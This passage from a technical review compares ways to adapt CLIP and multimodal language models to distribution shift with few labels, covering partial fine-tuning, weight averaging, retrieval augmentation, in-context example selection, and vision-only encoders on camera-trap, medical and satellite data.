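A soup resembles the hyperparameter ensemble but takes no longer to run than a single encoder. A soup and WiSE-FT address different problems. Write each model as $\theta_i=\theta_0+\delta+e_i$, where $\theta_0$ is the zero-shot weights, $\delta$ is the change that all the models share, and $e_i$ differs from run to run. Averaging the models makes the $e_i$ partly cancel but keeps all of $\delta$. If every run learned the backgrounds of the same ten camera traps, that knowledge is part of $\delta$, and only averaging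 with the zero-shot weights, as WiSE-FT does, reduces it.

Combining models can help at sixteen shots too. Li and colleagues split an ImageNet support set into four random parts, trained a prompt on each, and let a small network weight the four prompts while they fine-tuned the encoder. Their method averaged 61.0% accuracy on the four ImageNet variants, compared with 59.4% for ordinary fine-tuning with weight averaging. The parts did not differ in domain, so knowledge of separate domains cannot explain the gain, which must come from the learned prompts or from combining them.

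### How much of the encoder to tune

Wang, Liu and Kong (2025), in *Robust Few-Shot Vision-Language Model Adaptation*, compared ways of fine-tuning CLIP ViT-B/16 on sixteen images per ImageNet class. They varied how many of the encoder's twelve blocks they tuned, from none to all, always starting with those nearest the output. They initialized the head with text vectors averaged over eighty prompts. The learning rate was 0.000001 for the encoder and 0.001 for the head. They chose the stopping point by accuracy on the same ImageNet images they used to measure ID accuracy, which slightly inflates the ID scores.

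One version tunes only the image encoder and the head, with cross-entropy. The other, contrastive tuning, trains both of CLIP's encoders with a loss like the one from pre-training. For a batch $\mathcal B$ of images with features $v_i$ and class texts $t_i$, the contrastive loss is

$$-\frac{1}{|\mathcal B|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal B}\left(\ln\frac{e^{v_i\cdot t_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j\in\mathcal B} e^{v_i\cdot t_j/\tau}}+\ln\frac{e^{v_i\cdot t_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j\in\mathcal B} e^{v_j\cdot t_i/\tau}}\right).$$

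Each cell gives ID accuracy, then average accuracy on the four variants:

| Blocks tuned | Image encoder only | Contrastive, both encoders |
|---|---|---|
| None (top linear layer only) | 73.88 / 60.01 | 72.12 / 59.50 |
| Top 1 | 74.93 / 60.98 | 73.25 / 60.61 |
| Top 2 | 75.06 / 61.28 | 73.62 / 61.29 |
| Top 3 | 74.86 / 61.34 | 73.66 / 61.47 |
| Top 4 | 74.29 / 61.21 | 73.61 / 61.33 |
| Top 5 | 73.78 / 61.03 | 74.48 / 59.90 |
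| Top 7 | 73.23 / 61.44 | 74.41 / 59.31 |
| Top 9 | 72.99 / 61.41 | 74.50 / 59.13 |
| All 12 | 72.81 / 61.29 | 74.33 / 58.24 |

Wang and colleagues recommend tuning the top four blocks of the image encoder. Their method reaches 74.29% accuracy on ImageNet (in-distribution, ID) and 61.21% on its variants (out-of-distribution, OOD), compared with 74.33% and 58.24% for contrastive tuning of all blocks. The two methods differ in both the loss and the number of blocks tuned. When four blocks are tuned with either loss, the OOD accuracies are within about a tenth of a point of each other.

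When only the image encoder is fine-tuned, the number of blocks tuned hardly affects OOD accuracy, which stays between 61.0% and 61.4% from one block to twelve. ID accuracy, however, falls by more than two points from its peak at two blocks. Limiting the number of blocks therefore does more to prevent overfitting to the support set than to protect against the shift. Tuning two blocks gave slightly higher ID and OOD accuracy than the recommended four.

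With contrastive tuning, OOD accuracy is 1.4 points lower with five tuned blocks than with four, while ID accuracy is 0.9 points higher. One extra block seems unlikely to cause such a sudden change, which could instead come from a difference in training settings. FLYP, which is contrastive tuning of all blocks, lost accuracy on ImageNet-A, where tuning all blocks of the image encoder alone scored 6.1 points higher.

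Contrastive tuning has another problem when there are few classes, because the loss treats the text of every other image in the batch as a wrong answer. In a batch of 64 from ImageNet's thousand classes, few images share a class. With thirty species, each species would appear about twice per batch, and the loss would count the text of one coyote image as wrong for the other.

Giving the head a higher learning rate than the top four blocks mainly improves the fit to ImageNet. When both used a rate of 0.000001, ID accuracy fell from 74.29% to 72.86%, but OOD accuracy rose from 61.21% to 61.50%.

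Wang and colleagues repeated most of their methods on three support sets. The standard deviation of average OOD accuracy ranged from 0.03 to 0.29 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the three-point deficit of full contrastive tuning. Differences of 0.1 or 0.2 points between rows of the table are not reliable.

### Adding retrieved images and adversarial features

Wang and colleagues then added two kinds of training data to the top-four-block method. For the first, retrieval augmentation, they searched the captions of LAION-400M for each class name, ranked the matches by text similarity, and kept up to 500 images per class, or 471,876 in total. Nobody checked these images by hand, and some show the wrong thing, such as a lemon-coloured umbrella returned for "lemon".

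The second is adversarial perturbation, which changes an image's features $z$ to make the model more likely to misclassify them. Each of ten steps applies

$$z\leftarrow z+\eta\,\text{sign}(\nabla_zL_{\text{CE}}),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, and no feature may end up more than 0.01 from its original value. The model trains on the original and altered features with equal weight.

Retrieval raised OOD accuracy by 2.3 points and lowered ID accuracy by 0.8. Perturbation raised both by about 0.6. Using both at once gave an ID accuracy of only 73.55% and took 20.1 hours for ten epochs, compared with 0.4 hours for the basic method. They therefore split training into two stages, a method they call SRAPF. The model first trains on the support set and the retrieved images together, and then on the support set alone, with perturbation. The two stages took 4.5 hours. These are the ID and average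 OOD accuracies at each number of shots:

| Method | 4 shots | 8 shots | 16 shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head | 71.44 / 59.55 | 72.45 / 59.77 | 73.74 / 60.29 |
| All image-encoder blocks | 70.93 / 60.70 | 71.74 / 61.05 | 72.81 / 61.29 |
| Top four blocks | 71.64 / 60.98 | 72.87 / 60.62 | 74.29 / 61.21 |
| Top four, perturbation | 72.32 / 61.26 | 73.51 / 61.36 | 74.87 / 61.83 |
| Top four, retrieval | 72.06 / 62.98 | 72.59 / 63.23 | 73.46 / 63.54 |
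| Two stages (SRAPF) | 74.56 / 63.84 | 75.35 / 64.28 | 76.44 / 64.38 |

Most of the benefit of the second stage comes from returning to clean, balanced support images. Without perturbation, the second stage reached 75.82% ID and 64.16% OOD accuracy, and perturbation added 0.6 and 0.2 points respectively. With four labelled images per class, the full method was more accurate than the basic method with sixteen, both ID and OOD. But it also trained on hundreds of retrieved images per class, so it is not a four-shot method in the usual sense.

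### Does retrieval bring in the test domain?

Retrieval helped mostly on the two test sets made of renditions, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, which account for 93% of the total gain across the four test sets. Compared with the basic method at sixteen shots, retrieval raised accuracy by 4.3 points on ImageNet-Sketch and 3.5 on ImageNet-R, but by only 0.4 on ImageNetV2 and 0.2 on ImageNet-A.

The likely reason is that the retrieved images include renditions. The strict classifier that Mayilvahanan and colleagues used labelled 8% of LAION images as renditions and missed many more. If the retrieved images have a similar share, at least 38,000 of them are renditions, more than twice the number of images in the 16-shot support set. ImageNet-Sketch would then no longer be out of distribution relative to the adaptation data.

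Copies of test images cannot account for the whole 4.3-point gain on ImageNet-Sketch. About 3.1% of that dataset has near duplicates in LAION-400M, so retrieving them all and correcting every affected prediction would have raised accuracy by only about 3.1 points. Most of the effect is probably domain contamination. One could test this by using a domain classifier to remove renditions from the retrieved images, then repeating the training. If the gains on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R mostly disappeared, the retrieved renditions caused them.

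The two-stage method also gained 2.5 points on ImageNetV2's ordinary photographs, so its advantage does not depend entirely on renditions. Someone who needs to classify sketches should still retrieve sketches, but a gain made this way is not evidence of robustness to an unseen domain. Wang and colleagues warn that retrieval may fail on specialised tasks whose images differ from those in public collections.

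### Why sixteen shots and all of ImageNet give opposite results

Part of the contrast comes from the weak single-prompt baseline, which averages 57.15% on the variants. Wang and colleagues start fine-tuning from averaged prompts, so the model's starting accuracy is probably close to the 59.4% that Wortsman and colleagues report for such prompts. Tuning the top four blocks raised average OOD accuracy by 1.8 points over that figure, compared with 4.1 points over the single-prompt baseline.

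| Model (CLIP ViT-B/16) | ImageNet | V2 | Sketch | A | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, averaged prompts | 68.3 | 61.9 | 48.2 | 49.8 | 77.6 |
| 16 shots, top four blocks | 74.3 | 66.7 | 49.7 | 51.0 | 77.5 |
| 16 shots, all blocks | 72.8 | 65.6 | 49.3 | 51.9 | 78.4 |
| All of ImageNet, all blocks | 81.3 | 70.9 | 46.3 | 36.7 | 65.6 |

When four blocks are tuned with 16 shots, about two thirds of the gain is on ImageNetV2. Even so, with all blocks tuned, accuracy on ImageNet-R rose by 0.8 points at 16 shots but fell by 12.0 points with the full training set.

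A random head can't explain this, because both studies started from text vectors, although a random head does lower accuracy on shifted data further. Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned the same encoder on all of ImageNet from a random head and got 52.4% on ImageNet-R and 27.8% on ImageNet-A, with ID accuracy almost equal to that of the text-start model. The missing directions don't explain it either, since sixteen images per class span no more directions than the full training set does. On that argument alone, few-shot tuning should do more harm than tuning on the full set.

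The learning rate can greatly change how much accuracy fine-tuning loses on shifted data. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned on all of ImageNet for ten epochs at learning rates of 0.00003 and 0.000003. ImageNet accuracy differed by only 0.3 points between the two rates, but out-of-distribution accuracy differed by as much as 8 points. Full fine-tuning had lowered average accuracy on five shifted test sets by 4.3 points, so a difference of 8 points could turn that loss into a gain.

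The number of training steps matters too. Ten epochs process 12.8 million images on all of ImageNet but only 160,000 at sixteen shots. Running all 50 epochs on a 16-shot support set also did harm. In the earlier comparison of stopping rules, it lowered OOD accuracy by 1.3 points and left the model no better than its probable starting point.

The learning rate and the number of steps together limit how far the weights can move. Wang and colleagues used the optimiser AdamW, which changes each weight by at most roughly the learning rate per step. Their best 16-shot models were trained for about 2,500 steps at a learning rate of 0.000001, so no encoder weight could move much more than 0.0025. Training for ten epochs on all of ImageNet at 0.00003, with the same batch size, would make that limit 2,400 times as large. The weights actually move much less than these limits allow because many steps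 cancel out.

Chopra, Halbe and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Robustness*, directly measured how far the weights of a smaller CLIP model moved during fine-tuning on ImageNet. Ordinary fine-tuning moved them by 38% of their original length, and WiSE-FT by 8%. Fine-tuning methods that moved the weights further tended to have lower zero-shot accuracy ($r=-0.82$). This correlation is only suggestive, because the methods also differed in other ways, and several used adversarial training.

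WiSE-FT provides a cleaner test, because changing $\alpha$ changes only the distance moved along a fixed line. Moving halfway to the model trained on all of ImageNet raised average OOD accuracy from 59.4% to 64.4%, and moving the rest of the way lowered it to 54.9%. Training on the full set therefore taught the model something useful for shifted images, but the full change was too large. The larger number of labelled images did not cause the loss of robustness. At $\alpha=0.15$, the averaged model scored 74.8% on ImageNet, close to the 16-shot model, and 63.1% on the variants, compared with 61.2% for the 16-shot model.

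Li and colleagues found the same when they held out whole domains. Fine-tuning with weight averaging gave an average accuracy on DomainNet's held-out domains of 57.6% with eight shots, 59.8% with sixteen shots and 60.2% with all the images, compared with 56.2% for the zero-shot classifier. These support sets covered several domains, which makes it easier for extra labels to help.

A low learning rate does not always preserve CLIP's accuracy on other datasets. In *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP*, Xia (2026) compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at the same four learning rates, from 0.000001 to 0.00005. Xia trained the models on pet breeds and tested them on CIFAR-100, a dataset of a hundred everyday categories. CLIP's accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 60.2% before fine-tuning. Averaged over the four rates, it was 58.0% after LoRA and 8.5%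 after full fine-tuning, so even the best rate for full fine-tuning gave an accuracy of at most about 34%.

This test measures knowledge of other classes, which a model can lose while staying accurate on shifted images of the classes it was trained on. Equal learning rates also don't guarantee equal changes to the model, since LoRA applies the rate to small added matrices. At the lowest rate, LoRA barely learned the task, reaching 19.1% accuracy on the pet breeds. At 0.00005, it reached 91.9% on the breeds and still had 51.9% accuracy on CIFAR-100, so its advantage did not come only from failing to learn.

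For the camera traps, the ecologist could initialize the head from the species names, tune the top two to four blocks at a low learning rate, and save both the old and the new weights. One training run for each split of the traps is then enough to compare $\alpha=0$, 0.25, 0.5 and 1 at held-out traps. If accuracy is highest at 0, the encoder should stay as it was. If accuracy is still rising at 1, a higher learning rate or more blocks may be worth trying.

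## Giving the examples in the prompt of a multimodal language model

A user can adapt a multimodal language model by in-context learning, which means putting labelled photographs before the test image in the prompt and asking for the test image's class. The model's weights do not change, so it keeps everything it learned in pre-training, but a badly chosen example can still lead it to a wrong answer.

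A fine-tuned model has the same weights for every test image. With in-context learning, the user can choose new examples each time. If $C(x)$ is the part of the support set that goes into the prompt with test image $x$, the prediction is

$$f(x)=\arg\max_k P(k\mid C(x),x).$$

OOD accuracy therefore depends on the rule that picks $C(x)$ as well as on the model. For a dark photograph from a new trap, a good rule might pick dark photographs from the old traps, which narrows the gap between the support data and the test image. No rule can do this if the ecologist has labelled only daytime photographs.

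Many papers on in-context learning count every example as a shot, so "seven-shot" can mean seven images in total rather than seven per class.

### One example can be worse than none

Zhou, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Large Multimodal Models to Distribution Shifts*, tested in-context learning on four medical datasets: Camelyon17, HAM10000 (seven skin diseases), NIH Chest (fifteen classes of X-ray) and COVID (three types of pneumonia). They chose these from eleven because multimodal models did little better than guessing on them. The examples came from different domains from the test image, such as other hospitals. The prompt contained the class of each example, a list of the possible classes and an instruction to answer with a confidence score and reasons.

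This was the accuracy of their main model, Gemini Pro, with at most one example:

| Example in the prompt | Camelyon17 | COVID | HAM10000 | NIH Chest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.2% | 52.8% | 32.6% | 13.3% |
| Random | 53.9% | 44.5% | 25.7% | 9.0% |
| Nearest, by CLIP features | 59.9% | 51.7% | 28.7% | 10.4% |
| Nearest, by fine-tuned features | 62.8% | 54.2% | 40.9% | 13.4% |

A random example in the prompt lowered accuracy on all four datasets, though the drop on Camelyon17 was well within the variation between runs. The effect also depends on the model. GPT-4V and Claude 3 Opus, which Zhou and colleagues tested only on HAM10000, did better with a random example than with none.

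To measure how much the choice of example matters, Zhou and colleagues tried fifty examples, one at a time, with each of 77 images from one Camelyon17 hospital. Gemini got 54.5% of these images right without an example. For 94.8% of them, at least one of the fifty examples led to the right answer. The 40-point difference, which Zhou and colleagues call a potential gain, greatly overstates what a selection rule could achieve, because with only two classes, even a model that guessed at random would almost certainly be right at least once in fifty tries.

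### Choosing examples by similarity

The usual selection rule picks the support images whose features have the highest cosine similarity to those of the test image. This requires an image encoder, which may fail under the shift. As with Tip-Adapter's cache, the nearest examples may then have the same grass at a camera trap, or the same stain on a tissue slide, as the test image rather than the same class. *In-Context Learning for Wound Classification with Small Multimodal Language Models* (2026) adds that the nearest examples can be so alike that they repeat information. Camelyon17 is the only dataset in the table on which giving the model the nearest neighbour chosen by CLIP worked better than giving it no example.

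Zhou and colleagues' own method, InvariantSelectPR, first fine-tunes the encoder on labelled images from the source domains. For an image with features $z$, let $z^+$ be the features of another image of the same class, possibly from another domain, and $z_j$ those of images from other classes. Training minimises

$$L_{\text{CE}}-\lambda\,\mathbb E\left[\ln\frac{e^{z\cdot z^+/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z\cdot z_j/\tau}}\right].$$

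The second term pulls images of one class together across hospitals and pushes different classes apart. The method then uses the new features to pick the nearest neighbours.

This selection was better than CLIP's on all four datasets, but it clearly beat using no example on only two of them, Camelyon17 and HAM10000. On COVID, the average gain was small because accuracy fell from 62.2% to 39.9% on one domain and rose from 44.2% to 67.1% on the other.

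With seven examples, the gain over no examples reached 34.2 points on Camelyon17 and 16.9 on HAM10000. Most of this probably comes from the encoder, because a CLIP encoder that Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned in a similar way gained 32.4 and 12.3 points when used alone as a classifier. If the images the encoder retrieves are usually of the right class, Gemini could score well by repeating the most common label in the prompt. A simple vote among the retrieved labels would be the right baseline for measuring what the language model adds. An ecologist who has fine-tuned an encoder this well may not need the language model.

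### Do models learn from the examples or copy them?

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Mimicking or Reasoning*, tested whether models copy from the examples in the prompt by taking those examples from a different dataset than the query. The task was visual question answering, in which the model answers a free-form question about an image. They used two datasets, OK-VQA, whose questions require general knowledge, and TextVQA, whose questions are about text in the image. Matched examples come from the query's own dataset, and shifted examples come from the other one.

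With an older model, OpenFlamingo, accuracy rose steadily as they added matched examples but hardly at all with shifted ones. They also varied whether they drew the examples at random or retrieved the most similar ones. Qwen2.5-VL-3B had these accuracies on OK-VQA:

| Number of examples | Matched, random | Matched, retrieved | Shifted, random | Shifted, retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.1% | 54.1% | 54.1% | 54.1% |
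| 1 | 56.6% | 56.4% | 54.9% | 50.6% |
| 8 | 55.7% | 58.3% | 53.4% | 49.2% |
| 32 | 55.4% | 59.1% | 52.8% | 48.6% |

At 32 examples, retrieval added 3.8 points when the examples came from the same dataset as the question and subtracted 4.2 points when they did not. Copying answers from the examples would produce this pattern, because similar questions from the same dataset often have the same answer, while the answer to a similar-looking TextVQA example is usually wrong for an OK-VQA question. A model that had learned a general way of answering should not do worse when the examples are more similar to the question.

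The evidence for copying is still indirect. Huang and colleagues show individual cases of copied answers but did not count them or test shuffled labels. Answer format may explain part of the pattern, since the scoring on these two datasets can mark a correct answer wrong for having an extra word, and matched examples show the expected format. Shifted examples also helped in one case, when examples from OK-VQA raised IDEFICS2's score on TextVQA from 64.6% to 69.1%, slightly above its best result with matched examples (68.4%).

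Huang and colleagues then tried to make the examples more informative by adding written rationales, which explain each answer step by step. They tested models from 3B to 72B parameters, along with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Models trained to reason wrote the rationales for their own examples. These are the results with matched examples on M³CoT, a dataset of questions that take several steps to answer:

| Model | Content of examples | No examples | 8 examples |
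|---|---|---|---|
| VLM-R1 (3B) | Rationale and answer | 53.1% | 52.9% |
| InternVL2.5-8B-MPO | Rationale and answer | 73.5% | 63.4% |
| LLaVA-CoT (11B) | Rationale and answer | 56.3% | 51.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Answer only | 70.2% | 68.4% |
| VL-Rethinker-72B | Rationale and answer | 74.9% | 76.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Answer only | 62.5% | 64.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Rationale and answer | 71.4% | 74.7% |

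The reasoning models were more accurate when the examples included rationales than when they gave bare answers. LLaVA-CoT scored 42.3% with eight bare answers and 51.0% with rationales, but it was more accurate without any examples. The quality of the rationales made little difference. Huang and colleagues removed examples that the model had answered wrongly, or supplied rationales from the dataset for the model to rewrite. For four of five reasoning models, these steps changed accuracy by less than 2.5 points.

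They also repeated the comparison of matched and shifted examples on two other datasets with newer models, using a language model to judge the answers. Neither kind of example was consistently better. Overall, their results are stronger evidence that examples often fail to help than that the shift causes the failure.

Showing a model one example at a time can stop it from repeating the most common label. In *Decompose, Compare, and Decide*, Wang, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) ask the model whether the test image and one support image belong to the same class, then average the score for "Yes" over each class's support images. They also replaced class names with labels such as "Class 1". This lowered the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning even on standard benchmarks, so much of that accuracy came from the names rather than the examples. The model could still mistake a shared background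 for a shared class, and classifying thirty species with sixteen photographs each would take 480 comparisons per test image.

### What newer models do

Newer models can make better use of examples. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models to count the legs of animals, including edited ones such as a three-legged peacock. Qwen3-VL 32B got 32.1% right without examples and 54.4% with sixteen similar examples. With sixteen examples of counting drawn shapes, it got 43.5% right, about half the gain, even though the images were very different. When the examples asked for the colours of drawn shapes instead, accuracy fell to 20.2%.

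Wang and colleagues also shuffled the labels in a simpler set of tasks with drawn shapes. With 32 shuffled examples, the accuracy of the 235B version of Qwen3-VL fell from 81.1% to 57.5%, while the 2B version stayed near 63.5%. The large model's answers depended far more on the labels in the prompt, so wrong or misleading examples are a greater danger for it.

Qwen3-VL 32B's accuracy at counting legs also depended on which examples it was given, with a standard deviation of 14.6 points across ten sets of sixteen examples. The examples lowered its accuracy on animals with the normal number of legs by 7 points.

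Examples can also reduce accuracy when the test data haven't shifted. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (Rostami, 2026) tested Qwen2-VL-2B on sorting photographs into four categories. The model got 94% right with no examples and 38% with 64 correctly labelled examples. Rostami reports the same effect in some other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *TwinICL*, Xue, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models the same sixteen examples as words or as pictures. Accuracy was 12 to 29 points lower with pictures.

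Zhang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *From Source Bias to Target Evidence*, do vary the source of the examples. On everyday photographs from VQAv2, accuracy was 47.9% with four examples from the same dataset, but 26.4% with four from PathVQA, a pathology dataset. Their remedy is to add unlabelled images from the test domain, using the model's own answers as labels. For each candidate example $e$, they find the likeliest answer $a$ to the question about test image $x$ and compute

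$$\ln P(a\mid e,x)-\max\{\ln P(a\mid e,x_{\text{blank}}),\ \ln P(a\mid e_0,x)\},$$

where $x_{\text{blank}}$ is an uninformative image and $e_0$ is a typical example from the source dataset. They keep $e$ only if this is positive. If the answer is just as likely with a blank image, it does not depend on what the test image shows. The method raised accuracy with PathVQA as the source from 26.4% to 36.6%. It would suit camera traps, because a new trap soon produces plenty of unlabelled photographs, but the model's own wrong answers can end up as examples.

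No published study seems to have tested the strongest models of 2026 while varying how much the test images differ from the examples. Results for Gemini Pro or Qwen2.5-VL are a poor guide to how the 2026 models would behave, so anyone who plans to use one of the 2026 models should test it.

### A test with four prompts

Suppose the ecologist picks six species that occur at several traps and 300 unpublished photographs of them. Each photograph goes into four prompts, with the same question and list of species:

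| Prompt | Examples |
|---|---|
| None | No examples |
| Matched | One photograph of each species from the same trap, taken on other days |
| Shifted | One photograph of each species from other traps |
| Shuffled | The same photographs as in "shifted", with the species names swapped at random |

The examples should show the species in the same order in "matched" and "shifted". The ecologist should draw new examples for every test photograph, so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky set.

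Suppose accuracy is 70% without examples, 78% with examples from the same trap, 62% with examples from other traps, and 45% when the names in the examples are shuffled. The model should then classify photographs from new traps without examples, because examples from other traps lower accuracy by 8 points. The further drop with shuffled names means that the names affect the answers. If exactly one of two prompts gives the right answer for 20% of the photographs, the 95% margin on the difference in accuracy is about ±5 points, or more if photographs from one trap tend to give similar results.

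Shuffling the labels can't distinguish copying from learning, because wrong labels also mislead a model that learns from the examples. To help tell them apart, the ecologist can replace the bobcat example for each coyote photograph with a bobcat photograph that has a very similar background, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. If the model then calls 20% of the coyotes bobcats, up from 5%, it is probably copying the label of the example that looks most similar. Selecting examples by overall similarity would then be risky at new traps.

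## Choosing a starting model for wildlife, medical and satellite images

CLIP learned from web captions, which mention dogs and cars far more often than tumour cells or crop diseases. For specialised images, a vision-only encoder may be a better starting point, but it has no text encoder, so it can't classify anything until someone trains a head on labelled images.

### A benchmark with real shifts and fewer labels

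Singh and colleagues compared CLIP with vision-only encoders on ImageNet, iWildCam and Camelyon17. They trained on part of each dataset and tested on shifted versions of ImageNet, on photographs from other cameras, and on tissue from another hospital. They used three training sizes for each dataset:

| Dataset | Training images | Images per class |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,000 / 5,000 / about 13,000 | 1 / 5 / about 13 |
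| iWildCam | 1,370 / 12,973 / 25,931 | 1 to 480 / 1 to 4,802 / 1 to 9,604 |
| Camelyon17 | 3,000 / 15,000 / 30,000 | 1,500 / 7,500 / 15,000 |

Only the ImageNet sizes are few-shot in the usual sense. Camelyon17 has two classes, so a 16-shot support set would have 32 images, and the smallest size tested is more than ninety times as large. The Camelyon17 results are therefore weak evidence about tiny support sets.

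The main comparison used encoders of one design, ViT-B/16. Two of them, DINO and MSN, learned from ImageNet's photographs without labels. DINO learned to give matching features to different crops of a photograph, and MSN to give matching features to a photograph with and without parts hidden. Singh and colleagues froze each encoder and trained a head from random starting values, which for CLIP means discarding the class names. These are average per-class accuracies over the three training sizes:

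| Model | iWildCam ID | iWildCam OOD | Camelyon17 ID | Camelyon17 OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 9.7% | 16.8% | 50.5% | 51.6% |
| CLIP, trained head | 23.8% | 19.1% | 84.9% | 77.3% |
| Trained on ImageNet-21k labels | 16.8% | 16.9% | 85.2% | 81.1% |
| Trained on ImageNet labels | 22.3% | 18.6% | 83.4% | 83.2% |
| MSN | 24.8% | 19.7% | 86.4% | 78.8% |
| DINO | 27.4% | 19.8% | 86.9% | 84.3% |

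DINO was seven points more accurate than CLIP on tissue images from the new hospital, although the two differed by only two points on ID images. The choice of encoder mattered much less on camera-trap images. ID accuracy varied by more than ten points between the trained heads, but OOD accuracy varied by only three.

On ImageNet's shifted test sets, CLIP with a head trained from a random start averaged 27.5%, ahead of MSN (22.8%) and DINO (22.0%). Zero-shot CLIP got 57.4%. The random start therefore lowered CLIP's accuracy by about thirty points on these test sets, where the class names were useful, but the names were almost useless on Camelyon17.

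The type of head can matter as much as the encoder. With a small MSN encoder on Camelyon17, logistic regression got 69.7% at the new hospital and a head based on cosine similarity got 75.7%. Singh and colleagues compared the types of head only on MSN and used the better one for every encoder, so it may have suited CLIP less well.

The averages over training sizes hide how much DINO and MSN depend on the number of photographs. With 1,370 photographs, DINO got 13.8% at new cameras and MSN 14.2%, both below zero-shot CLIP's 16.8%. With 12,973 photographs, both exceeded 21%. The ecologist has 480 photographs of thirty species, about twice as many per species as in the smallest iWildCam set but far fewer than in the next one. With so few, a vision-only encoder with a simple head could easily do worse than zero-shot CLIP.

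### Which robustness methods worked with fewer labels

Singh and colleagues then tried several methods that improve robustness when labels are plentiful. The table gives OOD accuracy at each training size. "Head first" means training the head before fine-tuning the whole model. The figures for adapted CLIP models are averages of two runs.

| Method | iWildCam, 1,370 | 12,973 | 25,931 | Camelyon17, 3,000 | 15,000 | 30,000 |
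|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 16.8 | 16.8 | 16.8 | 51.6 | 51.6 | 51.6 |
| DINO, frozen | 13.8 | 21.9 | 23.8 | 86.4 | 83.9 | 82.7 |
| DINO, head first | 18.4 | 27.1 | 30.2 | 85.4 | 79.5 | 80.2 |
| CLIP, head first | 19.9 | 23.9 | 29.8 | 80.8 | 76.8 | 71.0 |
| CLIP, model soup | 16.8 | 22.7 | 25.1 | 76.2 | 78.7 | 81.0 |
| CLIP, WiSE-FT | 22.9 | 31.6 | 35.4 | 88.9 | 86.8 | 87.8 |

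Head-first fine-tuning raised DINO's accuracy at new cameras by about five points or more, but lowered its accuracy on tissue at all three training-set sizes. With the full Camelyon17 training set of 302,436 images, the same method had raised accuracy on tissue by 8.6 points over ordinary fine-tuning. A method that improves accuracy with hundreds of thousands of labels can therefore reduce it with a few thousand.

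WiSE-FT on CLIP was the only method that improved robustness on all three datasets at every size. Singh and colleagues conclude that averaging weights is promising, but their Camelyon17 result doesn't support this. They used ID images to choose $\alpha$ from 0, 0.5 and 1, and selected $\alpha=1$, which keeps the fine-tuned weights without averaging. Average OOD accuracy was 60.0% at $\alpha=0.5$ and 87.7% at $\alpha=1$. Averaging with the zero-shot weights helps only if the zero-shot model already has some ability at the task.

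The best model on tissue was CLIP after ordinary fine-tuning, starting from a head built from the class names. It also beat frozen DINO by about three points on average, reversing the order in the first comparison. But its settings were chosen using 33,560 labelled ID images, which nobody with a small support set would have.

It's unclear why this model did so much better than CLIP fine-tuned head first. The class names "tumor" and "normal" gave almost no useful information, so a better starting classifier can't be the reason. The head-first model's ID accuracy fell as labels increased, from 87.6% to 81.3% and then 76.1%. More labels from the same hospitals should not lower accuracy, so its training settings were probably a poor fit for the larger sets. Its low scores are therefore weak evidence against head-first fine-tuning.

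On ImageNet, most of WiSE-FT's apparent benefit came from CLIP. With one image per class, WiSE-FT scored 39.2 points higher on the shifted test sets than an MSN encoder with a trained head, but zero-shot CLIP already scored 38.7 points higher than the MSN encoder.

Another method, RobustViT, trains a model to base its predictions on the object in the picture instead of the background. It raised MSN's OOD accuracy on ImageNet by 5.3 to 5.7 points at the three small sizes. Models for camera-trap images need this focus on the object, but Singh and colleagues tested RobustViT only on ImageNet. The method needs an outline of the object in each training image, which tissue slides don't have.

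### Why a second study favours CLIP

Vogt-Lowell, Lee and colleagues (2023) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Domain Generalization*. They compared CLIP with a vision-only network of the same design, ViT-B/32, on iWildCam and the satellite dataset FMoW. They trained on between 3% and 100% of the data and repeated each run three times. Fine-tuned CLIP beat the fine-tuned vision-only network at every training set size, on both ID and OOD images.

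Their measure on iWildCam was the macro F1 score, the average over classes of

$$F_{1,k}=\frac{2P_kR_k}{P_k+R_k}.$$

The recall $R_k$, or per-class accuracy, is the share of class $k$'s photographs that the model labels correctly. The precision $P_k$ is the share of photographs labelled $k$ that show $k$. Suppose a model correctly labels 80% of bobcat photographs, but only one in five of the photographs it labels "bobcat" shows one. Its accuracy on bobcats is 80%, but its F1 score is 32%. F1 is therefore the better guide for someone who wants to use the labels without checking each one.

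These are the OOD scores, in percent, at three of the training sizes:

| Model | FMoW accuracy, 3% of data | 10% | 100% | iWildCam F1, 3% of data | 10% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 17.8 | 17.8 | 17.8 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Vision-only, frozen | 22.7 | 27.0 | 31.8 | 13.9 | 16.6 | 19.7 |
| CLIP, frozen with new head | 30.8 | 35.4 | 40.4 | 15.9 | 18.2 | 23.5 |
| Vision-only, fine-tuned | 24.3 | 37.6 | 49.2 | 9.7 | 13.5 | 19.9 |
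| CLIP, fine-tuned | 37.9 | 45.2 | 55.6 | 18.2 | 22.1 | 25.4 |

The two studies disagree less than their abstracts suggest. Singh and colleagues froze CLIP in their main comparison, while Vogt-Lowell and colleagues got their best CLIP models by fine-tuning the encoder and using the class names. When Singh and colleagues also did this, using WiSE-FT, CLIP did better on images from new cameras than a DINO model whose head was trained before full fine-tuning. The gap was about 4.5 points at the two smaller training sizes and 5.2 at the largest.

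Much of the remaining disagreement between the two studies comes from their choice of comparison models. Vogt-Lowell and colleagues don't state how they pre-trained the vision-only network. If they used labelled images, as is common for such networks, the two studies' results agree for frozen encoders too. In the benchmark, CLIP with a trained head beat both label-trained encoders on images from new cameras and lost only to DINO and MSN, by less than a point.

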